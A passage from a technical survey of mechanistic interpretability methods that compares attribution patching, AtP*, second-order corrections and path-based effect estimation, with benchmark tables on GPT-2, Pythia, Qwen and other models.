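Removing an earlier component lowers the score difference by 12, from 10 to −2, and the attention weight $A$ falls by 0.88, to 0.12. The gradient at the original point is $A(1-A)=0.000045$, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only $12\times0.000045=0.0005$, which underestimates the change by a factor of about 1,600.

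The gradient at the ablated run also gives a wrong estimate. It is 0.105, which predicts a change of 1.26, but a weight can't change by more than 1. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between the two runs predicts a change of 0.886, close to the true 0.881. This is integrated gradients again, applied to the path between the original and ablated activations.

### AtP* and its test for missed components

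Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, proposed two corrections to attribution patching and called the corrected method AtP*. Their softmax correction replaces one query or key, recomputes the attention weights exactly, and uses a gradient only for what happens afterwards. If $A$ and $A'$ are the weights before and after the replacement, the estimate is

$$\sum_j(A'_j-A_j)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_j}.$$

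In the example above, the method would use the true drop of 0.88. Calculating the true change for every query and key takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. But the correction applies only to changes in the queries and keys. For an earlier head that affects attention through them, the method still passes a gradient back through the saturated softmax.

The other correction, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. Suppose a component adds 2.0 directly and later layers respond with −1.9, for a total of 0.1. If a gradient estimates the response as −2.0, the component appears to do nothing. GradDrop repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. A component whose effects cancel in the full estimate then gets a high score in the runs that block the cancelling layer. The average helps find such components but no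 longer estimates their total effect.

Kramár and colleagues also checked whether AtP* had missed any important components. They patched random sets of components together and compared the average effect of sets that included a given component with that of sets that didn't. They then used a statistical test to put an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the method's top 1,024. The test relies on the effects of components in a set roughly adding up. Backup heads violate this assumption, although a random set that includes both a head and its backup could reveal an effect that patching either alone would miss.

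AtP* tests its method on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, which are now old. On a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, ordinary attribution patching ranked many influential queries and keys far too low in Pythia-12B. Many of these had caused large changes in attention, and the softmax correction produced most of the improvement. GradDrop greatly improved the scores of a few neurons, but it helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to depend on the prompt.

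AtP* was designed to find influential components, which researchers would then patch individually, so Kramár and colleagues evaluated its rankings. They gave no evidence about how closely its estimates matched the sizes of the effects, so a good AtP* ranking can't replace the freeze-and-release runs.

### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, evaluated the sizes directly. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, their estimate is

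$$\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

Computing the second term takes one additional backward pass. They also treat a second term that is large compared with the first as a sign that attribution patching is probably unreliable for that component. For bigger changes, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and add up the estimates.

The table shows some of their results for attention heads and MLPs. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Facts" means prompts that test factual recall.

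| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

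On the name prompts, the five-step method removed most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama, but a single correction doubled it in Pythia 410M. On the fact prompts, large errors remained with every method. Integrated gradients and the stepwise correction should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases. In Qwen, their estimates were similar but did not match the measured effects, and in Gemma, five steps were no better than one. This suggests that something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements on these prompts.

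Zhang and Wang's best example of a missed component is head 4.11 in GPT-2's name-completion circuit. Activation patching ranked it seventh, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang's correction raised it to twelfth. They call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues classified it as a previous-token head, which influences the induction heads' keys. If that classification is right, the gradient underestimated a routing effect.

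A single second-order correction would not fix the estimate for the saturated head in the earlier example. It adds about 0.003, which raises the predicted drop from 0.0005 to 0.004, while the actual drop is 0.88. Saturation makes all the derivatives at the starting point small, so a correction computed from them is small too. The second-order term would still serve as a warning, because it is six times the first-order term. Using five steps would give a predicted drop of 1.01.

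Zhang and Wang argue that methods such as AtP* correct only for the nonlinearity next to the component, while most of the error comes from the rest of the network. Their main evidence is from the activation functions of MLP neurons, where local curvature had almost no correlation with the network's curvature. This doesn't show that the softmax correction fails for queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax. They left AtP* and RelP out of their comparison because those methods score different units.

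The tests included GIM, a method that changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation. It was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests, but it was designed to select whole circuits rather than measure single components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead uses a small number of exact patches to learn the errors in the remaining estimates. It also warns that accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee a faithful circuit when one intervenes on all of them together.

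### Following one path at a time

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, instead isolate the effect of one complete path from the input to the logits. For a path from $a$ through $b$ and $c$, let $x$ be each part's original input and $f$ the function it computes. Removing the path gives

$$\Delta_a=-f_a(x_a),$$

$$\Delta_b=f_b(x_b+\Delta_a)-f_b(x_b),$$

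$$\Delta_c=f_c(x_c+\Delta_b)-f_c(x_c).$$

One then adds $\Delta_c$ to the last residual vector and recomputes the logits. Parts outside the path keep their original outputs. In a counterfactual version, $\Delta_a$ is the difference between $a$'s outputs on two prompts.

Each step recomputes the part's own nonlinearities, so the path's effect can include a change in where a head attends. But this effect combines routing with copying, and separating them still requires freezing the attention pattern. Path effects also aren't generally additive, since two paths can meet at the same softmax or gate.

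There are far too many paths to test them all. Brunello and colleagues search backward from the logits and extend a path only if its effect so far exceeds a threshold. They assume that a longer path never matters more than the shorter one it extends. This assumption can fail when effects cancel. If two paths contribute +2 and −2 through the same last component, their shared final step has no net effect, and the search discards both.

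They compared IPE with other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). The benchmark keeps a method's highest-scoring connections and measures how much of the model's performance remains at different circuit sizes. CPR is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, the value at which the circuit matches the full model, so lower is better. The table gives their name-completion results.

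| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of connections | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged between activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| IPE, counterfactual | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

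EAP is attribution patching applied to connections. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that EAP-IG reduces saturation by averaging gradients at points between the two prompts' embeddings. The version in the table averages gradients between the two prompts' activations instead. It had a higher CPR than EAP in both models, especially Qwen-2.5, but no better CMD in GPT-2. Counterfactual IPE did almost as well as exact patching in GPT-2 but was close to random in Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search found too few paths in the deeper model.

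Even exact patching had a poor CMD in Qwen-2.5, so accurate scores for individual connections don't ensure a good circuit. The rule for selecting connections also matters. Nikankin and colleagues started from EAP-IG scores and discarded connections whose sign was uncertain. On their GPT-2 validation prompts, this improved CPR from 2.93 to 3.19 but worsened CMD from 0.041 to 0.097, because CPR rewards leaving out components that work against the answer, while a good CMD requires including them.

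### Sizes published for each pathway

The table collects figures for the pathways that DLA leaves out. Completeness scores are absent because they measure errors in reconstructing MLP outputs.

| Pathway | Study | Models and parts | Output | Size | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final scale | Baroni and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, attention heads | Correct token's logit | 49% | Summed gap between DLA and direct effect, divided by summed direct effects |
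| Final scale | Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, entropy neurons | Loss | About 80% | $1-\text{DE}/\text{TE}$, from absolute changes |
| Final scale | Rushing and Nanda | GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA 7B, attention heads | Correct token's logit | "Possibly 30%" | Repair due to the scale, divided by DLA |
| Final scale | Gupta and colleagues | Six Pythia models, copying heads | Difference between two names | 3–18% | Scale's share of total repair |
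| Attention routing | *Whose Effect Is It?* | Six small models, whole residual vectors | Logit difference | 10% | Summed effect lost when later patterns are frozen |
| Attention routing | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, four steering heads | Difference between two names | 6.71 nats | Total change after inverting both signals |
| Attention, routing and copying | Gao and Gao | Qwen3-4B, twenty heads | Difference between two labels | 25% | Effect lost when inputs to attention in layers 30–35 are frozen |
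| Choice of experts | Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, expert outputs | Logit difference | 9% and 7% | Average effect size lost when later choices are frozen |

The four figures for the final scale have different denominators and cover different components, so they can't be averaged or ranked.

The routing figures aren't comparable either. Gao and Gao's 25 percent includes copying but covers only six layers, while the 10 percent excludes copying and covers every later layer. Wang and colleagues' 6.71 nats is a total effect, and calculating how much of it was routing would require a run in which the name movers' attention patterns stayed frozen.

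The 10 percent for routing and the 7 to 9 percent for experts are the most comparable figures, since both compare a live pathway with a frozen one and measure a logit difference. But they come from different kinds of model and intervention, so adding them would not give the combined effect of the two pathways in any model. None of the studies in the table appears to report runs for all four combinations of freezing and releasing scale and routing, so the size of the interaction between them is unknown.
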